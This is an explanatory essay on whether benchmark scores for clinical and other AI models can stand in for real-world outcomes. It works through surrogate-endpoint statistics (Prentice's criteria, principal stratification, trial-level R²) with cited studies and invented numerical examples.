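A trial is also evidence only about its own site, users and model version. Fosset and colleagues describe a model that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment. It did well at the hospital where researchers trained it, but little better than chance elsewhere. Raman and colleagues suggest a public database of trials that would show which assumptions have held in which settings. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, is less hopeful about applying results from other sites, and finds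 that neither the choice of model nor the published literature reliably shows whether a particular site will benefit.

Measuring locally, the usual answer, is hard for a small clinic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 4% of visits to 3%, a trial needs about 5,300 visits in each group. A clinic with 1,000 visits a month would need almost 11 months to fill both groups.

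Mondal and Bhardwaj respond to complaints about cost by arguing that the cost of an evaluation should be compared with the harm it prevents. That comparison leaves out the patients who go without a useful system while the evaluation is running. Monitoring after release is quicker, and Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that it should be routine. But monitoring detects harm only once the system is in use, and without a comparison group it can't show that the system caused a change.

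Most of these authors would accept some indirect evidence. Raman and colleagues accept validated surrogate endpoints where measuring the true endpoint is impractical. Mondal and Bhardwaj would let developers use inexpensive measures in everyday work after calibrating them against results from deployment, as drug researchers do with biomarkers. A benchmark validated in this way could count towards a decision to deploy, which the rule in *Position* would not allow.

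## The case for validating the benchmark first, and Prentice's criteria

People who hold the third view would let a hospital approve a model change on a benchmark score alone, but only after researchers had shown that gains on that benchmark go with gains in the outcome. Regulators approve blood pressure drugs in much the same way, based on their effect on blood pressure. The clearest statements of this view come from companies that constantly run randomized experiments on their own users. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe a score that Meta computes before any user sees a new version of its AI assistant. They think the score can help the company choose which versions to test, but "only if its relationship to online outcomes is measured rather than assumed".

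To measure that relationship, they compared the score's predictions with the results of 27 randomized experiments, which gave 489 comparisons between a new version and the current one. They fixed the scoring method before the last 113 comparisons, and in these it never predicted a clear effect in the wrong direction. The raw score, before calibration against earlier experiments, did so 31 times. Checking a score against outcomes can evidently make it much more useful, although Meta still bases its launches on randomized experiments.

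Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a team can skip the experiment only if past score gains predicted outcome gains for comparable changes and the team keeps checking that they still do. On this view, a benchmark is valid only for a stated outcome, class of changes and group of users.

Meta's experiments used people's engagement with the assistant over seven days as the outcome. A patient may return to a chatbot because its first answer was wrong, so a score that predicted engagement perfectly could still be useless to a clinic.

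The class of changes is the set of model changes similar enough that evidence from past ones applies to the next. Ten experiments with reworded prompts may be of little use for predicting the effect of switching to a new underlying model. Schultzberg has to assume that the next change comes from the same population as the earlier ones, and calls this the strongest assumption in the paper.

In *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners*, Knowlton and Parast (2026) point out that a surrogate can be a valid replacement for the true endpoint in some people and a poor one in others. Among users of a medical model, an experienced pharmacist may catch most of its wrong doses, while a patient at home may catch almost none, so the same gain in accuracy could help the patient far more.

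Benchmark designers often report a different kind of validation, showing that their AI grader marks answers as physicians would. This is evidence that the marks are right, but Schultzberg points out that it doesn't show whether outcomes improve when the score does.

Validation can also go out of date. Once a hospital approves changes on the score alone, it stops collecting outcomes for them, so it would not notice if the score stopped predicting outcomes. Schultzberg proposes picking some of those changes at random and running the outcome study anyway.

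Validating the benchmark first is appealing because a hospital network could pay for outcome studies once and use the results for several later model updates. The cost of those studies depends on what counts as validation. The first formal test, which Prentice proposed in 1989, uses data from a single trial.

### Prentice's definition and criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, reserved the word "surrogate" for a measure that researchers can use to test whether a treatment has any effect on the true endpoint. To qualify, the measure must change in response to the treatment if and only if the true endpoint does.

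For a model change, let *Z* be 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. Let *S* be the score on a single query, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *Y* be the outcome, 1 if the clinician makes the right decision and 0 otherwise. Prentice's definition is then

$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(Y \mid Z) = f(Y)$$

Here *f*(*S*) is the distribution of grades over all queries, and *f*(*S* | *Z*) is their distribution under one version of the model. The left side means that both versions get the same grades, and the right side means that both lead to the same outcomes.

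Prentice also proposed conditions that researchers can check with trial data. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set them out as four criteria:

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model change affects the outcome | $f(Y \mid Z) \neq f(Y)$ |
| 2 | The model change affects the score | $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$ |
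| 3 | The score is related to the outcome | $f(Y \mid S) \neq f(Y)$ |
| 4 | Given the score, the outcome no longer depends on the model change | $f(Y \mid S, Z) = f(Y \mid S)$ |

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet because it requires the score to capture the whole effect of the model change on the clinician's decisions. Once we know whether an answer was correct, knowing which model version produced it should not help us predict whether the clinician decided correctly.

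A relationship between benchmark scores and outcomes is not enough to validate the benchmark. In people with AIDS, a fall in CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, was repeatedly associated with shorter survival, but Buyse and Molenberghs note that it is not a valid surrogate for survival.

### An example with 80% and 90% accuracy

Suppose a hospital compares two versions of a model (all the numbers are invented). The old version answers 80% of clinicians' questions correctly and the new one 90%. With either version, clinicians make the right decision 95% of the time after a correct answer. After a wrong answer they still decide rightly 60% of the time, because they catch some of the errors. The shares of right decisions are

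$$\text{old: } 0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.880$$

$$\text{new: } 0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.60 = 0.915$$

Right decisions rise from 88.0% to 91.5%, and all four criteria hold. The new version improves both the score and the decisions. Clinicians make the right decision more often after a correct answer (95%) than after a wrong one (60%), and these rates are the same for both versions. Decisions improve only about a third as much as accuracy because clinicians already made the right decision after most wrong answers.

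Now suppose that clinicians come to trust the new version and check it less carefully. After a wrong answer from the new version, they decide rightly only 40% of the time:

$$\text{new: } 0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.895$$

The gain shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.5, although the model is just as accurate as before. The fourth criterion fails because what happens after a wrong answer now depends on which version of the model gave it.

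Researchers usually test this criterion with a regression. For a yes-or-no outcome, Callegaro and Tibaldi (2019), in *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials*, use a model of the form

$$\text{logit}\, P(Y = 1) = \mu + \beta_S Z + \gamma_Z S$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The coefficient $\beta_S$ is the effect of the model change that remains after adjustment for the score. The score passes if the data show that $\gamma_Z$ differs from zero and fail to show that $\beta_S$ does.

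This regression assumes that the treatment's remaining effect is the same after correct and wrong answers. In the example, the effect occurs only after wrong answers, so the regression would average it with the zero effect after correct ones. Buyse and Molenberghs therefore advise researchers to test first whether the remaining effect varies with the surrogate. They constructed data in which the average was zero even though the fourth criterion failed.

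### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates capture an entire effect, so statisticians also estimate how much of it they capture. The proportion of treatment effect explained is

$$\text{PTE} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta}$$

Here Δ is the total effect of the model change on the outcome, and $\Delta_S$ is the residual effect, which remains when the score is held fixed. To find the residual effect, Knowlton and Parast compare outcomes under the two treatments at each value of the surrogate. They then average the differences, weighting each by how common that surrogate value is in the control group.

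In the hospital example the control group is the old version, with 80% correct answers and 20% wrong ones. When clinicians check both versions equally well, the residual effect is zero and the proportion explained is 1, as it should be. When they check the new version less carefully, the calculation becomes

$$\Delta_S = 0.80 \times (0.95 - 0.95) + 0.20 \times (0.40 - 0.60) = -0.04$$

$$\Delta = 0.895 - 0.880 = 0.015$$

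$$\text{PTE} = 1 - \frac{-0.04}{0.015} \approx 3.67$$

A score can't explain 367% of an effect. The formula gives this result because more correct answers add 5.5 points but weaker checking subtracts 4, leaving a net gain of 1.5, and 5.5 divided by 1.5 is 3.67. Knowlton and Parast acknowledge that the definition doesn't keep the measure between 0 and 1, and they cite an argument that values above 1 can still be meaningful. In this case the value is at least a warning that something besides accuracy has changed.

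A proportion explained of 100% can hide the same problem. Suppose clinicians trust the new version more and so follow all its answers more readily. After a correct answer, they decide rightly 99% of the time instead of 95%, and after a wrong answer, they do so 44% of the time instead of 60%. The residual effect is 0.80 × 0.04 − 0.20 × 0.16 = 0, so the proportion explained is 100%. Right decisions rise to 93.5% overall, but a patient whose clinician gets a wrong answer is in considerably more danger than before.

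The proportion explained is also unstable when the total effect is small. If clinicians made the right decision after 26% of the new version's wrong answers, it would be 69. At 24% it would be −71, and at 25% it would be undefined because the total effect would be zero.

### Why passing the test is weak evidence

Buyse and Molenberghs applied these methods to a trial in which 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys sight, took either interferon-alpha or a placebo. The drug was harmful. After a year, 54% of the patients on it had lost at least three lines of vision on an eye chart, compared with 38% on the placebo. They asked whether a loss of two lines at six months could have served as a surrogate for the one-year outcome.

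The first three criteria held. Patients who had lost two lines at six months had almost 20 times the odds of a three-line loss at one year. After adjustment for the six-month result, the drug's effect at one year was no longer statistically significant, so the fourth criterion seemed to hold too. But the six-month result explained an estimated 45% of the drug's effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −30% to 435%, so it might have explained all of the effect or none of it. Ten times as many patients with the same pattern of results would have narrowed the interval to between 22% and 75%, enough to show that the surrogate explained only part of the effect.

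Failing to detect a residual effect does not prove that there is none. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, conclude that the criteria can expose a poor surrogate but can never validate a good one. A poor surrogate is also more likely to pass in a small study, because a small study is less likely to detect the residual effect. If the hospital in the example logged 200 queries per version, it would have about 40 wrong answers from the old version and 20 from the new, and would detect the fall from 60% to 40% only about one time in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital would need roughly 700 queries per version. If the versions were wrong 2% and 1% of the time, it would need about 7,000 per version, because errors would be a tenth as common.

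Testing the first criterion also requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in right decisions from 88.0% to 89.5%, the hospital needs about 7,000 queries per version. Collecting that data means running the outcome study that the benchmark was supposed to replace. Buyse and Molenberghs recognize this difficulty and suggest that relaxing the criterion may be desirable.

A larger study doesn't remove confounding, where a third factor influences both the score and the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of low-risk cancer patients, who tend to do well on both the surrogate and survival, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. With AI, the difficulty of a case could likewise make scores and outcomes correlate.

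In another example with invented numbers, clinicians never read the model's answers. The new version comes with an automatic alert about drug interactions, which on its own raises the share of right decisions by 2 points.

| | Easy cases (70% of all) | Hard cases (30% of all) |
|---|---|---|
| Old version answers correctly | 95% | 40% |
| New version answers correctly | 98% | 70% |
| Right decisions with the old version | 95% | 60% |
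| Right decisions with the new version | 97% | 62% |

With the old version, clinicians make the right decision in 90% of the cases it answers correctly and 66% of those it answers incorrectly. This gap arises only because most of its correct answers are on easy cases. With the new version, the figures are 89% and 67%. Few trials could detect such small differences between versions, so the fourth criterion would appear to hold. The proportion explained is about 1.2, which attributes the entire gain to the new version's answers even though nobody read them.

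Randomization doesn't prevent this mistake. It gives both versions the same mix of easy and hard cases, but the correct answers still come disproportionately from the easy ones. Researchers can adjust for difficulty if they have recorded it, though a patient's chart may omit much of what made the case hard.

Problems can also arise when grades have more than two values. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* concludes that it largely does not. The paper shows that, if the fourth criterion holds, an effect on the true endpoint implies an effect on the surrogate. But an effect on the surrogate does not then imply an effect on the true endpoint, and someone relying on a benchmark needs that second implication.

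An artificial example by Buyse and Molenberghs shows how this can happen. Their surrogate has three unnamed categories. For a language model, these could be a wrong answer, an abstention and a correct answer.

| Grade | Right decisions after it | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20% | 10% of answers | 30% of answers |
| Abstention | 50% | 60% of answers | 20% of answers |
| Correct | 80% | 30% of answers | 50% of answers |

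Accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, but clinicians make the right decision 56% of the time with either version. The new version abstains less often, and the harm from its additional wrong answers exactly cancels the benefit of its additional correct ones. The second, third and fourth criteria hold, but the first fails because the change does not improve clinicians' decisions. Detecting that failure requires outcome data.

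These difficulties explain why the criteria have influenced how statisticians think more than which surrogates they accept. Buyse and colleagues consider them conceptually important but say they have not led to convincing claims of surrogacy. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls them "of limited usefulness in practice". For a hospital, their main use is probably to rule out a benchmark. If a reasonably large study finds that outcomes after wrong answers are much worse with the new version, the score is missing something important.

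### Principal stratification

Even that finding is hard to interpret, because the two versions get different questions wrong. The new version's remaining errors are probably on harder questions, where clinicians would have made more mistakes anyway. If clinicians made the right decision after 60% of the old version's wrong answers but only 40% of the new version's, the drop could therefore reflect harder questions rather than careless checking.

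Principal stratification deals with this by comparing like with like. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe the method, which the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002. Researchers group patients by the surrogate values they would have under both treatments, then compare outcomes within each group. For a model change, the groups consist of queries. The hospital example might divide up like this if clinicians really do check less:

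| Old version's answer | New version's answer | Share of queries | Right decisions, old version | Right decisions, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 78% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong | Correct | 12% | 60% | 95% |
| Correct | Wrong | 2% | 95% | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8% | 60% | 40% |

Frangakis and Rubin require that a treatment affect the true endpoint only if it also affects the surrogate, so outcomes should be the same for both versions wherever both answers get the same grade. Outcomes match when both answers are correct but differ when both are wrong. The last row compares the same kind of question under both versions, so harder questions can't explain the fall.

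In a drug trial, researchers can't observe these groups. Each patient takes either the drug or the placebo, and nobody sees what the surrogate would have been under the other treatment. Statisticians therefore have to rely on assumptions that the data can't fully test.

Software makes this much easier. A hospital can send a logged question to both versions and grade both answers, even though the clinician saw only one. It then knows which group each question belongs to. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on principal stratification, points out that treatment remains randomized within the groups, so its effect in each group is straightforward to estimate. The method works best for single questions, because in a longer exchange the clinician's second message depends on the first answer. A model may also answer the same question differently each time.

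### The data that the test requires

All these methods require randomly assigning each query to a version of the model, then recording both a grade and an outcome for that query. An offline benchmark provides only the grade, because no patient or client is involved.

Researchers can try to get around this by matching benchmark questions with similar real cases. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) did so with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The study took the questions a model had answered correctly and measured the model's accuracy on the matching real cases. The model did little better on these than on real cases in general, so a correct exam answer was weak evidence that it could handle a similar patient. Imperfect matches may partly explain this result. Even with perfect matches, the comparison would not measure what clinicians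 did with the model's answers.

A logged deployment could supply the missing data. The hospital would randomly assign the old or new version, store every question and answer, and later link each answer to what happened in that case. Graders would then mark a sample of the answers. Several choices in the design affect whether the result means anything:

- **Who gets which version.** If each question went to a randomly chosen version, clinicians would form one set of habits for both, and any decline in checking that came from trust in the new version would be invisible. Assigning each clinician to one version for several weeks avoids this but requires more data, because one clinician's decisions resemble each other. With 40 questions per clinician and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the 7,000 queries per version become about 20,000.
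- **Who sees the grades.** Doctors may treat a cancer patient more aggressively after a poor result on the surrogate, which, as Buyse and colleagues explain, can hide the relationship between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on survival. Similarly, if staff corrected every answer that a grader marked as wrong, wrong answers would look harmless. Grading should wait until the outcomes are in, and the graders should know neither the outcome nor the version.
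- **Whether the grader treats both versions alike.** Schultzberg gives the example of an AI judge that recognizes 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If it recognizes only 87% of the new version's good answers, a true improvement of 2 points can look like a decline of 0.25. Grading more answers would only make the wrong result more precise. Having people mark a sample from each version would help to detect the bias.

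The outcome must also be attributable to a particular query. A clinician may ask six questions about one patient, and whether that patient recovers can't be attributed to any single answer. The clinician's choice of drug is easier to attribute to an answer than the patient's survival, but it is a less direct measure of what the patient cares about.

A law firm would have an easier time, because it can trace each citation from the model's answer to the finished brief and see whether any false citations reached the court.

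Even a large and careful study would validate the score only for the change it examined. Buyse and Molenberghs stress that an imperfect surrogate is a surrogate only for a specific treatment. A hospital that had tested the move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could not assume that the same relationship between score and outcomes would hold for the next model. To rely on the score for an untested update, it would need to know whether score gains have predicted outcome gains across many earlier changes, a property statisticians call trial-level surrogacy.

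## Testing whether score gains predict outcome gains across many changes

A hospital that has studied one model change has one pair of numbers, the change in benchmark score and the change in its clinicians' decisions. It needs many such pairs to predict the effect of the next change. Drug researchers get theirs from past trials by estimating the drug's effect on the surrogate and on the true endpoint in each trial. They then plot one effect against the other and fit a line through the points. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* explains that each trial counts as one point, however many patients it enrolled.

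For a set of model changes, let $a_i$ be the effect of change *i* on the score and $b_i$ its effect on the outcome. The line is

$$b_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 a_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and the trial-level R² is the share of the variation in $b_i$ that the line accounts for. If it is 1, the score gain predicts the outcome gain exactly, and if it is 0, the score gain is useless for this purpose. Weir and Taylor recount that statisticians turned to this meta-analytic method because they soon recognized how much data it takes to judge a surrogate.

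This method suits offline benchmarks better than Prentice's criteria do, because it doesn't need a grade and an outcome for the same query. Researchers can measure a change's effect on the score with 3,000 test questions, for example, and its effect on the outcome with a randomized comparison in clinics.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for people planning trials, advises showing both that a surrogate predicts the outcome across patients and that treatment effects on the surrogate predict treatment effects on the outcome. Blood pressure meets both conditions, but many surrogates meet only the first.

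### Surrogates that worked, failed and stopped working

Buyse and colleagues compare two surrogates in breast cancer and describe a third, in colorectal cancer, that became less reliable over time.

| Surrogate | True endpoint | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tumour response, operable breast cancer | Event-free survival | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
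| Disease-free survival, early HER2-positive breast cancer | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Progression-free survival, advanced colorectal cancer, early analysis | Overall survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| The same, later analysis | Overall survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

Some breast cancer patients who take cancer drugs before surgery have no invasive tumour left when the surgeon operates, which is called a complete response. At any given time, these patients were relapsing or dying at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio for event-free survival 0.44). A doctor can therefore learn a lot about a patient's prospects from the response. But knowing which of two drugs produced more complete responses was almost no help in predicting which would keep patients free of relapse for longer.

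One reason is confounding by how dangerous the tumour is. Another is that a drug may affect survival in ways other than through its effect on the tumour. If the drugs that clear the most tumours are also the most toxic, the deaths from toxicity can cancel the benefit.

The result caused a long argument. Critics pointed out that the meta-analysis had only 12 trials, which mixed different types of tumour and compared very different treatments. Some concluded that the strong link between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients should be enough to accept the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues reject this, whatever the faults of the meta-analysis, because such a link can't show what happens to the outcome when a drug changes the surrogate. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts complete response for accelerated approval but wants evidence of long-term benefit before full approval.

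Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, was a far better surrogate in patients with HER2-positive tumours, which have too much of a growth-promoting protein. It also gives results much sooner, because a fifth of these patients have relapsed or died after about six years, whereas it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die. Both breast cancer surrogates are good at predicting which patients will have better outcomes, so that alone could not have shown which surrogate to trust.

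The colorectal result is perhaps the most worrying for anyone who hopes to validate a benchmark once and then rely on it. In the early trials, patients whose cancer had started growing again had only fluorouracil-based drugs to turn to. Later patients had better options, so how long the first drug had held the cancer back had less effect on how long they lived. Something similar could happen in a hospital that installs software to catch dosing errors. Because the software would catch many wrong doses anyway, a better model would prevent fewer of them than before. A relationship measured before the installation would then overstate the value of a score gain, even if the benchmark and the models had not changed.

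### How strong the link must be and how many trials it takes

There is no agreed R² above which a surrogate is acceptable. Ensor and Weir (2019), in *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory*, cite a suggestion that a surrogate is valid if R² is above 0.80 at both levels and poor if it is below 0.50 at either. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care publishes its own cut-offs, which *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls arbitrary.

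A hospital most needs to know how large a score gain must be to predict a better outcome, and R² doesn't measure that either. Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect for this purpose in 2006. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) defines it as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. To find it, researchers draw a prediction band around the fitted line and locate the point where the band's lower edge rises above zero. A weak relationship widens the band and so raises the threshold, possibly beyond what any real treatment could reach.

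Sofeu and Rondeau also explain a limit that more testing can't remove. A developer can add questions to a benchmark until the score gain is measured almost exactly, but as long as R² is below 1, the outcome gain predicted from it stays uncertain. A direct study of outcomes doesn't have this limit, because its error keeps shrinking as more patients enrol.

Estimating R² takes many trials. Ensor and Weir simulated trials of a surrogate with a known R² and recorded the typical estimate and 95% interval. The results for trials of 300 patients were as follows.

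| Number of trials | Weak surrogate (true R² 0.30) | Strong surrogate (true R² 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 (0.04 to 0.98) | 0.95 (0.50 to 1.00) |
| 10 | 0.39 (0.01 to 0.83) | 0.90 (0.54 to 0.99) |
| 20 | 0.31 (0.03 to 0.67) | 0.87 (0.62 to 0.97) |
| 30 | 0.30 (0.05 to 0.61) | 0.87 (0.67 to 0.96) |

With five trials, a weak surrogate usually seems to predict outcomes fairly well, because a fitted line can pass close to five points by chance. The typical intervals for the weak and strong surrogates stop overlapping only at 30 trials.

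Some researchers doubt that the method works even then. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated trials of cancer screening in which the surrogate was a diagnosis at an advanced stage. When screening affected deaths only by changing the stage at diagnosis, the correlation between its effects on advanced diagnoses and on deaths averaged only 0.61, an R² of about 0.37. When screening prevented advanced diagnoses but no deaths, the correlation was still 0.41. This happens because a trial arm that by chance contains more people with aggressive cancers will have both more advanced diagnoses and more deaths, even if screening saves nobody.

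The fitted line was more informative than the correlation. Sasieni and colleagues used it to predict the relative risk of death after a 15% fall in advanced diagnoses. The upper confidence limit averaged 0.93 for the valid surrogate and 1.03 for the invalid one, and only the first indicates a benefit. They would still rather test each causal step separately, for instance by checking whether cancers that screening can detect are less deadly when doctors find them early.

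They also object that by the time researchers have enough trials to validate a surrogate for a new kind of screening, the same trials will have shown whether the screening saves lives. This is less of a problem for language models, because a hospital faces a new model every few months, and knowing that the last 30 changes helped patients doesn't show whether the next one will.

### Treating each model change as a trial

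Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, adapted the method to language models in an October 2026 paper. In it, each change to an AI system takes the place of a drug trial, and evidence that a score is valid can come from four levels.

| Level | What researchers compare | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A grader's marks with human marks on the same answers | The marks are right |
| Cross-system | Scores of different models with people's judgements of those models | The benchmark ranks models as people do |
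| Unit | The score and outcome of the same user or query | Better answers go with better outcomes |
| Trial | Score gains with outcome gains, one change at a time | A score gain predicts an outcome gain |

Developers usually publish evidence from the top two rows, which can look much stronger than it is. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) compared six models' accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a test of diagnostic reasoning, with how capable evaluators thought the models were. A smoothed curve fitted the six points with an R² of 0.97, but a flexible curve will pass close to almost any six points. An evaluator's opinion of a model is also very different from a patient's recovery. Someone deciding whether to approve an update needs evidence from the bottom row.

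Good evidence at the unit level can't stand in for it, and Schultzberg proves this with two constructed examples. With *Z* again standing for the version, *S* for the score and *Y* for the outcome, every model change in the first example follows

$$S = \delta Z + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = \frac{c}{\delta}\,S + \text{noise}$$

where δ is 1 or 2 and *c* is +1 or −1, each drawn at random for every change. Within any one change, the new version affects the outcome only by way of the score, so all of Prentice's criteria hold. The effect on the score is δ. The effect on the outcome is δ × *c*/δ, which is just *c*, so it is equally likely to be good or bad however much the score rose. A hospital could validate the score perfectly on one update and then be wrong about the direction of the next one half the time.

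The second example is the reverse:

$$S = \delta Z + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = \delta Z + \text{separate noise}$$

Every change now affects the score and the outcome by exactly the same amount, so the score gain perfectly predicts the outcome gain. But the outcome still depends on the version after adjusting for the score, because each score is only a noisy measure of the new version's effect. Prentice's fourth criterion therefore fails, and a hospital that relied on this criterion would reject an ideal benchmark.

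Both examples show that a hospital has to collect data on many changes, however thoroughly it studies any single change. The examples are artificial, so they don't show how often real benchmarks behave like either one.

### Correcting for noise

A benchmark has a limited number of questions and an outcome study has a limited number of users, so both effects are measured with sampling error. This makes a real relationship between them look weaker than it is. Schultzberg illustrates this with an invented customer-support agent. A grader judges whether the agent's replies solve the problem correctly, and the outcome is the share of customers who don't need a human agent or a second contact within seven days.

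The true effects of different changes on the score have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the true effects on the outcome have one of 0.3 points. The standard errors of the estimates are 1 point and 0.3 points. If the true R² is 0.6, a team that simply correlates its estimates will find

$$0.6 \times \frac{2^2}{2^2 + 1^2} \times \frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.24$$

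and may well discard a useful score.

The team can correct for this by subtracting the error variances, which it knows from its sample sizes. The observed variance is 5 for the score effects, of which 1 is error, and 0.18 for the outcome effects, of which 0.09 is error. The covariance between them, about 0.46, needs no correction if the errors are independent. R² is then 0.46² ÷ (4 × 0.09), which is again about 0.6.

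The corrected estimate can still be inaccurate. Schultzberg simulated collections of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both effects. The uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53, but individual corrected estimates were typically off by 0.17.

Two common practices can make the correction misleading. One is taking the score and the outcome from the same conversations. If a hospital grades the answers its clinicians received and also records what happened in those cases, a run of difficult patients will lower both figures. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the two figures raised the estimated R² from 0.60 to 0.98. Using a separate set of benchmark questions makes correlated errors much less likely, because the difficulty of those questions doesn't affect the hospital's patient outcomes.

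The other is running outcome studies only on changes that have already done well on the benchmark. This narrows the spread of score gains in the records, so subtracting the full error variance can remove too much variation. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the records include only changes with above-average gains, and the corrected estimate of R² is 1 when the true value is 0.6. A team can correct for this if it knows the exact rule it used to select the changes, but teams probably rarely know it.

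### Approving, dropping or testing a change

Once a team has estimated the relationship, it can calculate the risk of approving a new change on its score alone. Schultzberg assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution. For the customer-support agent, the expected outcome gain after a measured score gain of *x* points is then

$$m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5)$$

with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points around that value. The average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05, which is where those two numbers come from. The formula gives these risks:

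| Measured score gain (points) | Expected outcome gain (points) | Chance that the outcome doesn't improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 2.94 | 0.28 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 4% |

A team that accepts a 10% risk would approve any change that gains at least 2.94 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect in this example. By the same reasoning, it would drop any change that loses more than 3.02 points and run an outcome experiment on the rest. It would approve 14% of changes, drop 6%, and still need the experiment for the other 80%, even though an R² of 0.6 is fairly strong and the team is assumed to know it exactly.

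The benchmark saves hardly any work when the relationship is weaker. At an R² of 0.3, the threshold rises to 4.84 points and only 2.6% of changes reach it, while at 0.9 it falls to 1.85 points and 27% reach it. A noisier benchmark also raises the threshold, to 5.18 points if the standard error of the score gain is 2 points instead of 1. For models that are right about 65% of the time, a standard error of 1 point requires about 4,500 questions per version if each version answers a different set, and fewer if both answer the same set.

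Real teams have to estimate the relationship from past changes, which adds to the risk. Schultzberg simulated teams that aimed for a 5% risk. Their average risk was lower than that, but a team with 100 past changes had a one in five chance of choosing a rule whose risk exceeded 5%. With 400 past changes, the chance was 6%. In the worst case, almost 17% of the approved changes failed to improve the outcome.

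The rule has a further weakness in medicine. It limits how often approved changes fail to help, but ignores how much harm the failures do. An update that leaves patients no better off counts the same as one that doubles the number of wrong doses. A hospital would want a separate limit on serious harm, but rare harms are much harder to estimate from past changes.

### Headlines and bank customers

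Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, 183 comparisons between two headlines remained. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise can't explain this low value, because both effects were measured fairly precisely and even an uncorrected estimate would have been about 68% of the true value. The threshold for approval was a gain of 134 points on a scale that ends at 100, so every headline had to be tested in an experiment.

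That is the right response to a useless score, and it is reassuring that the procedure fails in the safe direction. But the result is weak evidence about benchmarks in general. The model scored headlines for clarity while the outcome was clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by hiding the point of the story. A score designed to predict clicks might have done much better. A new headline is also not very similar to a new language model.

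*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging example. It describes ten versions of an agent at the digital bank Nubank that answers customers who ask where their new card is. For each version, the paper compares the fall in failures on offline tests with the rise in customer satisfaction in live experiments, both relative to a basic first version. The two best versions cut failures by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by 37 points. Another version did barely better than the first on the tests and raised satisfaction very little.

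Gupta and colleagues take this as confirmation that offline gains will translate into real ones, but they publish no R², and their design makes a strong correlation more likely. They used the test scores to screen out unpromising versions before any customer saw them, and this selection can inflate the estimate. The agent also gained features over time, such as the ability to reissue a card without human help. Ten versions of one steadily improving agent provide less information than ten separate changes, because anything else that improved over the same period would also correlate with satisfaction.

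### Why unlike changes should not be pooled

Analyzing prompt edits, new search tools and new models together can create a relationship between score gains and outcome gains that doesn't exist within any one type of change. The temptation to do so is strong because few organizations make dozens of similar changes.

Suppose that prompt edits tend to lower both the score and the outcome by 3 units, and that new models tend to raise both by 3. Within each group, effects vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1, and the effect on the score is unrelated to the effect on the outcome. R² is therefore zero for prompt edits and zero for new models. For the combined collection it is

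$$R^2 = \frac{3^4}{(1 + 3^2)(1 + 3^2)} = 0.81$$

which would pass the strictest of the usual cut-offs. All that the score really does here is tell new models from prompt edits, which the team knew already. It is useless for deciding between two new models.

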